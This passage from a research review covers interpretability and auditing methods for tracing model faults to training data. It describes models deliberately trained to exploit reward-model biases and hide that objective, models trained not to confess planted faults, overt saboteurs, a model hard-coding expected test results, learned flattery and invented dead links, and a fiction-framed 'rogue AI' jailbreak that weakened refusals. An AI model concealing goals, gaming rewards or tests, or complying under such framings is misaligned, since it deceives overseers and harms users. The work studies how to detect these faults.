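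The search that started from prompts had an R² of 0.58. This figure is more relevant to surprising faults, which tend to appear only on particular kinds of prompt. Many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

### Four ways to change what the model learns

Once an investigator has found an unwanted pattern, there are several ways to stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues tested four:

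- Data filtering removes the pairs, or the individual tokens, that show the trait.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trait. Developers leave the instruction out when the model is in use.
- Activation steering adds the trait's direction to the activations during training and stops doing so afterwards.
- Reward shaping changes the loss so that the trait no longer earns as much credit.

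Inoculation prompting and steering rely on the same reasoning. If an instruction or an added direction already makes the trait likely, the model has less need to change its weights to produce it. Reward shaping does this in the loss itself:

loss = −log σ( βΔ + λ(s_chosen − s_rejected) )

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and λ sets the size of the correction. Each pair changes the model's weights in proportion to 1 − σ. Suppose the chosen answer is more flattering by 1 unit. Without a correction, σ starts at 0.5. With λ = 2, it starts at 0.88, so the pair's initial influence falls from 0.5 to 0.12. A negative λ has the opposite effect and can strengthen a trait that developers want.

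### Weaker refusals

The audit found groups of pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. Many of the requests were framed as fiction. In one, the user describes a world called Cyberia where ethics do not apply, casts the model as a rogue AI and asks it to find a dealer in an unnamed substance. The chosen answer plays along. After DPO, the model became more willing to help with a request it had previously refused, which asked for details of an illegal weapon modification, supposedly for a thriller.

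Bhalla and colleagues measured the effect on four models. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO with 5% of pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
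| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

The Tulu model used a different preference dataset, so the problem is not limited to Dolci. DPO also improved every model's willingness to answer harmless requests. Reward shaping reduced harmful answers most, but it left three of the four models less willing to answer harmless requests than they were before DPO. Filtering kept most of the gain on harmless requests. Models trained with either method scored within about a point of ordinary DPO on general ability. These results use the best settings the researchers found for each method, so a developer choosing settings in advance might get worse results.

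The researchers removed pairs and retrained the model, so the experiment is good evidence that the removed data weakened the refusals. It does not show that fictional framings in particular were responsible, because the filter targeted any pair in which a compliant answer was preferred to a refusal. The filter scored answers along a refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. This much simpler method, which does not use latents, was enough to fix the problem that the feature map had helped reveal.

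### Invented links, flattery and fan fiction

Starting from prompts revealed narrower problems. One group of prompts asked for resources on sensitive subjects, such as the stigma of unemployment, and the chosen answers were full of web links. After DPO, the model produced many more links, most of them dead. On 100 test prompts, the number of dead links rose from 37 to 412. The model had learned to make its answers look well sourced, a form of hallucination that the training rewarded.

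Another group contained physics questions, and the chosen answers began with praise. One called a confused user's concern "profoundly valid". Bhalla and colleagues wrote 100 physics prompts with nonsense equations and had GPT-5.5 rate how much the model praised the user, on a scale from 1 to 7. DPO raised the average rating from 1.32 to 2.18 but made little difference on general tests of sycophancy, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change.

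The oddest group was comic fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The chosen answers told the story, and the rejected ones were refusals. An auditor would be unlikely to write a test for this, so it best shows what an open-ended search can add. The audit also found data that helped the model identify which benchmark a question came from.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | After the best repair | Share of the increase reversed |
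|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead links on 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Praise for nonsense physics (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
| Features of the fan fiction (average rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |
| Benchmarks correctly identified | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |

Only the reduction in dead links was statistically reliable, and it was small. It came from removing all 9,732 pairs that had a link in the chosen answer, almost 4 per cent of the dataset. If those pairs had been the main cause of the increase, removing them should have eliminated most of it. The model may also have learned the behaviour from a general preference for detailed, authoritative answers, which is spread across far more of the data.

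Bhalla and colleagues think these behaviours are hard to remove because each combines a kind of prompt with a kind of answer, and the model does not represent the combination separately. For the fan fiction, they found a much larger set of similar stories in data from an earlier stage of training. Filtering the preference pairs did not remove those stories.

### Planted goblins

The researchers also tested the repairs on traits they had planted. They rewrote about 5 per cent of the answers in the fine-tuning data to show a trait, and replaced about 5 per cent of the preference pairs with ones in which the chosen answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding disagreement, and bringing goblins into unrelated answers, a reference to a real problem at OpenAI. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins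 in about half of its answers to ordinary test questions.

All four interventions reduced the planted traits substantially, although removing individual tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence than for goblins, which depend on particular words. The paper's experiment is better evidence that the method can fix a known fault than that it can find one, though Goodfire presents the goblin test as proof of both. The researchers already knew what to look for, because they computed a direction for each trait from separate examples written to display it. Testing discovery would require giving the altered data to investigators who did not know which trait it contained.

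### Tracing a known fault with a probe

Investigators who already have examples of a fault can search for its source without an autoencoder. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied Olmo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, though it still refused them without the instruction.

The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the model refused before DPO and complied afterwards. They ran both answers through the earlier version of the model, averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted:

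fault direction = average of (activation for the new answer − activation for the old answer)

They did the same for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, subtracting the rejected answer's activation from the chosen one's. They treated a pair as a possible cause of the fault if its difference pointed in nearly the same direction as the fault, as measured by cosine similarity.

Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeating DPO cut the rate of harmful answers by 63 per cent. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78 per cent but slightly reduced mathematics performance. The dataset's answers came from 20 language models, and removing the answers from the four worst models cut the rate by 84 per cent, which suggests that the problem came partly from which models the dataset's creators chose.

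This is among the strongest evidence linking a fault to training data, because the team changed the data, retrained the model and measured the original behaviour. The team also tried two other ways of ranking the pairs. One had GPT-5-mini judge how toxic each answer was, and the other estimated each pair's influence from gradients, which show how training on it would change the model's weights. Both gave smaller reductions than the probe when the team removed 30,000 pairs, but larger ones when it removed the smallest number of pairs. Running the probe on the whole dataset, once it was built, cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

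The probe needs examples of the fault, so it is normally used after training. Goodfire also tried an open-ended version that grouped ordinary prompts and training pairs by the similarity of their activation differences. This revealed a group of harmful requests that the model had begun to comply with, but the researchers don't claim that this alone would have shown them the role of formatting instructions.

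### Biases from harmless-looking data

Training data can change a model's behaviour even when it contains nothing suspicious. Earlier research on "subliminal learning" showed that models can pick up a preference, such as a liking for a particular animal, from examples that never mention it, even lists of numbers. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects before training, a task they call Data2Behavior.

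Their method uses average activations instead of latents. Before training the model on the examples, they ran the examples through it and averaged the activations at the last token to get a vector h for each layer. They then asked the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, while adding αh to its activations. If the answers shifted towards pandas, they predicted that training on the data would have the same effect. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

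| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The method correctly predicted that the preference for Reagan would rise, but not by how much. It also predicted a rise for New York City, where the preference almost disappeared. The researchers tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, but someone predicting in advance would not know which value to choose.

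Keyword searches and GPT-4o's assessment of the data both predicted no bias. The comparison was bound to favour the new method, because the researchers had already used people and language models to remove examples with a visible connection to the bias. Still, it shows that any way of reading a dataset can miss what a model will learn from it. A list of labelled latents could also miss this if the signal is too faint or scattered to activate a relevant latent.

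Predicting took roughly a fifth to a quarter of the computing time needed to fine-tune Qwen3-14B. But every example in the biased datasets carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues have not tested biased data mixed with ordinary data. An investigator also has to know which preference to ask about.

### Comparison with simpler ways of reading data

Goodfire argues that latents have an advantage over text embeddings and language models. An embedding combines every aspect of a text in one list of numbers, so grouping texts by embedding usually groups them by subject. A language model reading the data has to predict what another model will learn from it, while latents show which concepts the trained model itself represents.

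The argument about embeddings has good support. When Jiang and colleagues searched for text from a "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding found a passage about loops, while the latents found a passage that kept repeating the same French phrase. Embeddings grouped a set of mathematics solutions by topics such as money and time, while latents related to reasoning grouped them by how the writer explained the steps. For an investigator, how an answer is written often matters more than its subject. Still, combining the two methods gave better search results than either alone.

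The comparison with language models is less clear. Jiang and colleagues planted ten texts with odd correlations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. They recovered the correlations using latents, but a language model's success varied with the order of the texts. The language model they tried on the Tulu data also missed "I hope it is correct". Latents revealed larger differences between datasets, using between an eighth and a half as many tokens. But *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) improved the language-model approach to comparing models' behaviour and found that it performed about as well as latents. The improved approach also tended to describe differences more abstractly, which may be more useful to someone looking for a general fault such as flattery.

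Goodfire's claim about the trained model's own concepts is also hard to reconcile with the Tulu result, where a 70-billion-parameter reader found a habit that an 8-billion-parameter model had learned. Any capable reader may be enough for patterns that are visible in the text. Using a language model is affordable, since GPT-5-mini judged 378,000 pairs for $500. The bigger limitation is that GPT-5-mini was given a specific question to answer about each pair. A pattern such as excessive praise for physics questions becomes visible only across many pairs, and latents provide a common set of labels for counting it.

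Bhalla and colleagues compared latents and probes as ways to stop Llama 3.1 8B from learning one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emojis or tables. Filters and reward corrections based on simple probes also suppressed other habits, apparently because a probe trained on bold text responded to formatting in general. Those based on latents were more selective but removed less of the targeted formatting, perhaps because the autoencoder had split bold text among several latents and the researchers used only one.

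## Tests on models with deliberately planted faults

An investigator who traces a failure to a latent or a set of training examples usually has no known cause to check the diagnosis against. Retraining the model can confirm a suspected cause but does not reveal causes the investigator missed. Researchers can therefore train a known fault into a model and ask people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. Some of these investigators have succeeded, but feature maps have usually helped them less than simpler tools, and success depends heavily on how the researchers planted the fault.

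### Anthropic's auditing game

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault and other teams try to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known example in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, even where the scores were wrong.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, later reused this model to test a newer tool, and describe how the model acquired its objective. Its training text included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an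 aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases and to conceal this. To win the game, investigators had to find the single objective behind all the odd habits, not just notice individual ones.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The tools included a sparse autoencoder. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active latents. Researchers also found a latent for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model. Latents about reward models were often active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply.

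According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the successful tools in these early experiments, including the latents, were useful largely because they helped investigators trace the odd behaviour to the training documents that had caused it. In a later version of the game, AI agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that an autoencoder may be little more than a complicated way to search for text that reveals the fault. Someone auditing a real model would not know which documents to include in the autoencoder's training data.

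Two other methods used in the game need no access to a model's internals. One is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The other is to remove the chat format and let the model continue raw text. Both can reveal information that the model has learned to withhold only when it answers as the assistant.

### Automated auditors

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can start AI agents afresh as often as they like, and so measure how much a tool raises the success rate. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in July 2025, reports that one agent working alone solved the 2025 game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

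Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were important to these wins. But the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be unrepresentative. A separate agent held hundreds of conversations with each model, without relying on the model's internals, and found 7 of 10 other planted behaviours. A person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

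### AuditBench

A tool can do well on one planted fault and badly on another, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 faults. The faults include inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

The researchers planted each fault in two ways. They fine-tuned some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained half to imitate replies with the confession edited out, and half with a method called KTO, which also penalised the original confessions. The combinations of fourteen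 faults, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's lightweight models. It could always converse with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the audit 16 times for every combination of model and tool. Allowing ten guesses raises the success rates, but the number was the same for every tool.

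| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

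The helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the responses. Without the helper, the same three methods did no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the auditor seldom used them or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the auditor never tried it.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested a sparse autoencoder, which showed the auditor the most active latents on 50 general prompts after a filter had removed incoherent groups. It helped little on any type of model. On the easiest type, trained on documents and to imitate edited replies, the five tools that used the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

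Latents clearly helped in one case that these averages obscure. When the auditor could only converse with a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, it identified the fault in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw latents about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and identified the fault in 8 of 16 runs. However, it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the prompting tools, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

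In another case, the auditor missed the planted fault despite receiving a relevant latent. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder returned a latent labelled as input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. It also mistook the steadily growing enthusiasm described in Petri's summaries of one model for sycophancy. A more capable auditor might have made better use of both clues, so the low score for latents partly reflects the auditor's limitations.

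### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes each activation in ordinary English instead of breaking it into a fixed set of latents. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training reduces the average error between the two:

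loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report accuracy as the share of variance explained, which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

share explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

For example, if guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the share is 70 per cent.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under study. A plain copy writes nonsense when it is given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first fine-tune both parts on activations paired with summaries of the preceding text written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step, the two parts explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the verbaliser writes descriptions of each activation and the reconstructor rebuilds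 the activation from each description. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. The finished versions explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

The loss does not require the text to make sense, so the two parts could develop a private code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the safeguard, a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's wording moves away from the style it learned from the summaries. The penalty seems to work, since the reconstructions became only slightly less accurate when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French.

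Readable descriptions can be false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA whose training began with implausible statements in place of sensible summaries. The finished NLA rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. An accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the description is true.

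Unlike a feature map, an NLA can name a concept that has no latent of its own, and an investigator can read its output directly. But a latent's strength comes from a simple formula, whereas the NLA's verbaliser is a language model that may infer things the activation does not contain. Nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given phrase. An NLA also has no fixed set of units to count across a dataset or lay out on a map, and it generates about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it too slow to run on every token of a long transcript.

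Researchers can steer a model by editing an NLA's description. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house". *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an NLA trained for one model still reconstructs activations well after light fine-tuning of that model, so investigators may be able to use one NLA to compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

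### NLAs in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model from the 2025 game. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text without the invented Oxford documents, then gave both tools to an auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose this auditor because it had not learned about the published game. This precaution will become harder to take as more models are trained on text that contains the answer.

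According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data found the hidden objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found that the NLA's descriptions of the reply mentioned known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected chocolate with the model's other habits.

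NLAs also helped auditors who could search all the training data. When auditors could search only the earliest training text, which contained the Oxford documents, they usually found those documents at once and the NLA added nothing. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. They mainly helped auditors link a habit they had already seen to its cause.

Two features of the test may have favoured the NLA. Its verbaliser started as a copy of the faulty model, so it had already learned from the invented documents, even though its own training text left them out. It might sometimes have mentioned reward-model biases because it had learned about them from those documents, not because the activation contained them. An auditor of a real model could use the same advantage, but the description would then be weaker evidence about what the model was computing at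 that moment. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, although they checked the grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand.

The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The 12 to 15 per cent is not comparable with the 13 per cent that a single agent achieved in 2025, because the auditor and its software were new.

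### The same fault planted in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way researchers plant a fault affects how easily others can read it from a model's internals. They used three harmless faults: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military matters. They used seven methods to plant each fault in two models of about 1 billion parameters.

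For six of the methods, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model on conversations, documents or preference pairs, alone or mixed with unrelated data. For the seventh, they went back to an earlier point in training and repeated the model's preference training with less than 2.5 per cent of the data altered or added, much as Goodfire's researchers did with their goblins. This is closer to how a fault might arise by accident. The researchers adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same fault showed it about equally often, because a more frequent fault would be easier to find with any diagnostic method.

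The models' internal activations still differed greatly. One of the researchers' tools, the logit lens, converts an activation directly into word probabilities. They applied it to the difference between each faulty model's activations and those of the model it came from. In the final layer, words related to the fault received 69 per cent of the probability in a model fine-tuned only on conversations about submarines, but 3 per cent in the model with altered preference training. Yet the two models mentioned submarines at similar rates, in 75 and 80 per cent of test responses.

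The team also made 96 "student" models by distillation, which means training one model on another's responses. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. Activation oracles identified the faults much less often in the students:

| Models | Share of judgements in which the oracle's output revealed the fault |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Models with altered preference training | 10.8% |
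| Students of models fine-tuned on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models fine-tuned on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models fine-tuned on preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Students of models with altered preference training | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of the data used to plant a fault leaves a trace in the model, and that a student model does not inherit this trace because it learns from its teacher's ordinary responses. But more realistic training does not always make faults harder to read. With unrelated data mixed in, which should resemble normal training more closely, the oracles were clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, clearly more accurate in two and about as accurate in four.

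Latents did badly at revealing the planted faults. The researchers applied a Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder to 12 of the faulty models and counted how many of the active latents had labels related to the fault. To estimate how many would seem related by chance, they repeated the count on models with a different fault. On general prompts, only one of the 12 models exceeded the chance level, and narrowly, with 6.2 per cent of latents related to the fault against a threshold of 5.7 per cent. On prompts about military matters, all five submarine models exceeded it. An investigator who already suspected the subject could therefore have learned something from the map, but one with no suspicion probably could not. The test used one layer, one autoencoder with 16,384 latents and the labels published on Neuronpedia, so a larger or better-labelled map might do better.

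### How far the success rates generalise

Every result from the auditing game comes from one model with one fault, planted in one way. These results include the three teams' wins, the agents' win rates of 13 and 42 per cent, and the results of the auditors with NLAs. If Anthropic had planted the same objective through altered preference data or distillation, the win rates might have been very different.

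AuditBench covers four ways of preparing a model, and auditors' success varied between them. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The same auditor with the same tools would therefore score 48 per cent on a benchmark of nine-tenths easy models and one-tenth hard ones, but 25 per cent if the proportions were reversed. Some of the difference between types may come from how often the models displayed their faults, which AuditBench did not equalise.

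Comparing two tools on the same model avoids part of the problem, because both are tested on the same fault, but the ranking can still change with the model. In AuditBench, tools that used model internals did better than ordinary conversation on the easiest models but worse on those trained with KTO. The advantage of NLAs over sparse autoencoders in the auditing game might also shrink or disappear on a model trained differently.

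The figures from *The Model Organism Lottery* cannot be used to correct the other success rates. Its models were much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, its planted faults were harmless, and its investigators worked from the tools' output and could not question the model. Its best results also came from comparing a faulty model with a clean earlier version, which auditors of a real model may not have.

### Planted and accidental faults

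A planted fault is often easier to find than an accidental one. Researchers usually add it in a short burst of training on a single subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and readable part of the model's activations. Ordinary training could spread the causes of a fault far more widely. When researchers plant a fault by training on documents, the documents clearly describe the model's behaviour, which may give a latent or an NLA something specific to pick up. An accidental fault may come without such a description, and it may not have a single cause that fits in one sentence.

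Concealment, by contrast, can make planted faults harder to find than accidental ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, while a model that acquires a fault by accident may reveal it when asked the right question. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the easier case, in which models don't hide their faults. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic openly and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. Including harmless models was an improvement on AuditBench, where every model had a fault and the auditor knew there was one to find. However, two harmless models are too few to estimate how often such an audit raises a false alarm.

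The best test on faults that nobody planted gave a discouraging result. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search ordinary responses for unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma made a coding error because a function's parameter names were misleading. For each edit, the agent sampled new responses and measured how much the frequency of the behaviour changed. These measurements provided known causes to check diagnoses against, without planting a fault.

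The researchers then asked another agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of the agent could read the model's activations through an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. All three tools had helped in earlier tests with planted faults, but here none of them led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone. The tools' output usually included both the suspicious part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one had caused the other. In the coding case, the NLA's description helped the agent make the right prediction, but in other cases the output omitted the relevant information or was misleading.

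Most of these behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories, and the transcripts contained clues to them. The model in Anthropic's game concealed its objective, so its transcripts contained far fewer clues and tools that read activations were more useful.

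## Checks for false findings

Investigators can often find a convincing explanation in a feature map even when the model contains nothing to explain. The map may offer tens of thousands of labelled latents, so a few will usually seem to fit any failure. Researchers check for this by repeating an analysis where it should find nothing, such as on a network with random weights, or by trying to make a latent respond to text that doesn't match its label. Many latents and several of the usual quality scores do badly on these checks.

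### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on versions of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A fully randomised model cannot predict text, so its latents cannot reflect anything it has learned.

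A language model then wrote labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score each label, a language model read passages with certain words marked and used only the label to judge whether the latent was active on those words. In the largest model studied, the AUROC scores for the randomised versions overlapped with those for the trained version. The scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

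The score does reflect information about the input words. The labels scored close to chance when the researchers gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word looked different each time. A random network passes the test because it still carries this information. In an untrained Pythia model, for example, one latent was active on the word "papers", and its label named the word correctly even though the model had learned nothing about it.

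To see how this can happen, suppose a word's vector x is a weighted sum of a few concept directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few concepts are active with the same strengths, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may even make activations sparser.

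Heap and colleagues found that in later layers, latents from trained models responded to a wider range of words, while latents from randomised models stayed tied to one word or a few. They don't conclude that latents from trained models are meaningless. But a good label score is weakest as evidence when a latent responds to a single word, because randomised models also produce such latents.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder rather than the language model. They gave the latents random directions. In one version, training could adjust each direction, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more. These autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

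The constraint is looser than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. Autoencoders with completely fixed directions did clearly worse, explaining 58 per cent of the variance in the activations compared with 85 per cent. Even so, the experiment shows that autoencoders can score highly without well-learned directions.

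Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features, so good reconstruction does not guarantee a latent for a rare cause.

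### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, regions of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run a very large number of tests without correcting for how many they ran, to show that this common practice could produce false findings.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model, with its weights randomised. On 300 sentences from film reviews, uncorrected tests found parts of the activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe also classified the reviews better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss as chance, because a random network still preserves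 information about the words.

The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like an average from a survey. Researchers compute it from limited data under certain assumptions, so they should report how uncertain it is and which rival explanations they have ruled out. One rival is that a random network would have produced the same result. To test this, they randomise the network B times, repeat the whole analysis each time, and compute

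p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

This comparison changed the results of three probing experiments, each with 100 random networks. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not significantly beat probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on the random versions only in the middle layers. In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The word vectors accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the last layer.

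A latent that fails this test can still cause a fault. A name's word vector alone can carry information about race, and that information can affect the model's output even if the model's layers add no further information about race. The test only prevents researchers from crediting the network's computation with information that was already in the input.

*The Dead Salmons* points out that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence. Suppose two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Removing either component leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the remaining one seems to explain it. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one does not help. An experimenter can resolve this by setting each component to 1 in turn while the input is 0. Either change turns the output to 1, so both components matter.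 In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, and the paper recommends reporting every explanation that still fits.

An investigator can browse a feature map for ideas without running these checks, but should run them before presenting an idea as the cause of a failure.

### Testing 131,072 latents at once

The problem in the salmon study can easily occur with latents too. Suppose an investigator compares true and false answers using an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, and keeps every latent whose difference would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. Even if no latent has anything to do with false answers, about 131 (131,072 × 0.001) will pass. Related latents tend to be active together, so false hits can also appear in groups, which could look like confirmation on a map.

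Suppose 40 latents really differ between true and false answers, and the test detects each of them 80 per cent of the time. The investigator gets 32 real hits and 131 false ones, so about a fifth of the hits are real. The table compares three remedies, assuming the test statistics follow a normal distribution.

| Procedure | Real latents found, out of 40 | Expected false hits |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.001, no correction | 32 | 131 |
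| Bonferroni correction | 7 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg correction | 14 | 0.7 |
| Threshold of 0.001, repeated on a second sample of equal size | 26 | 0.13 |

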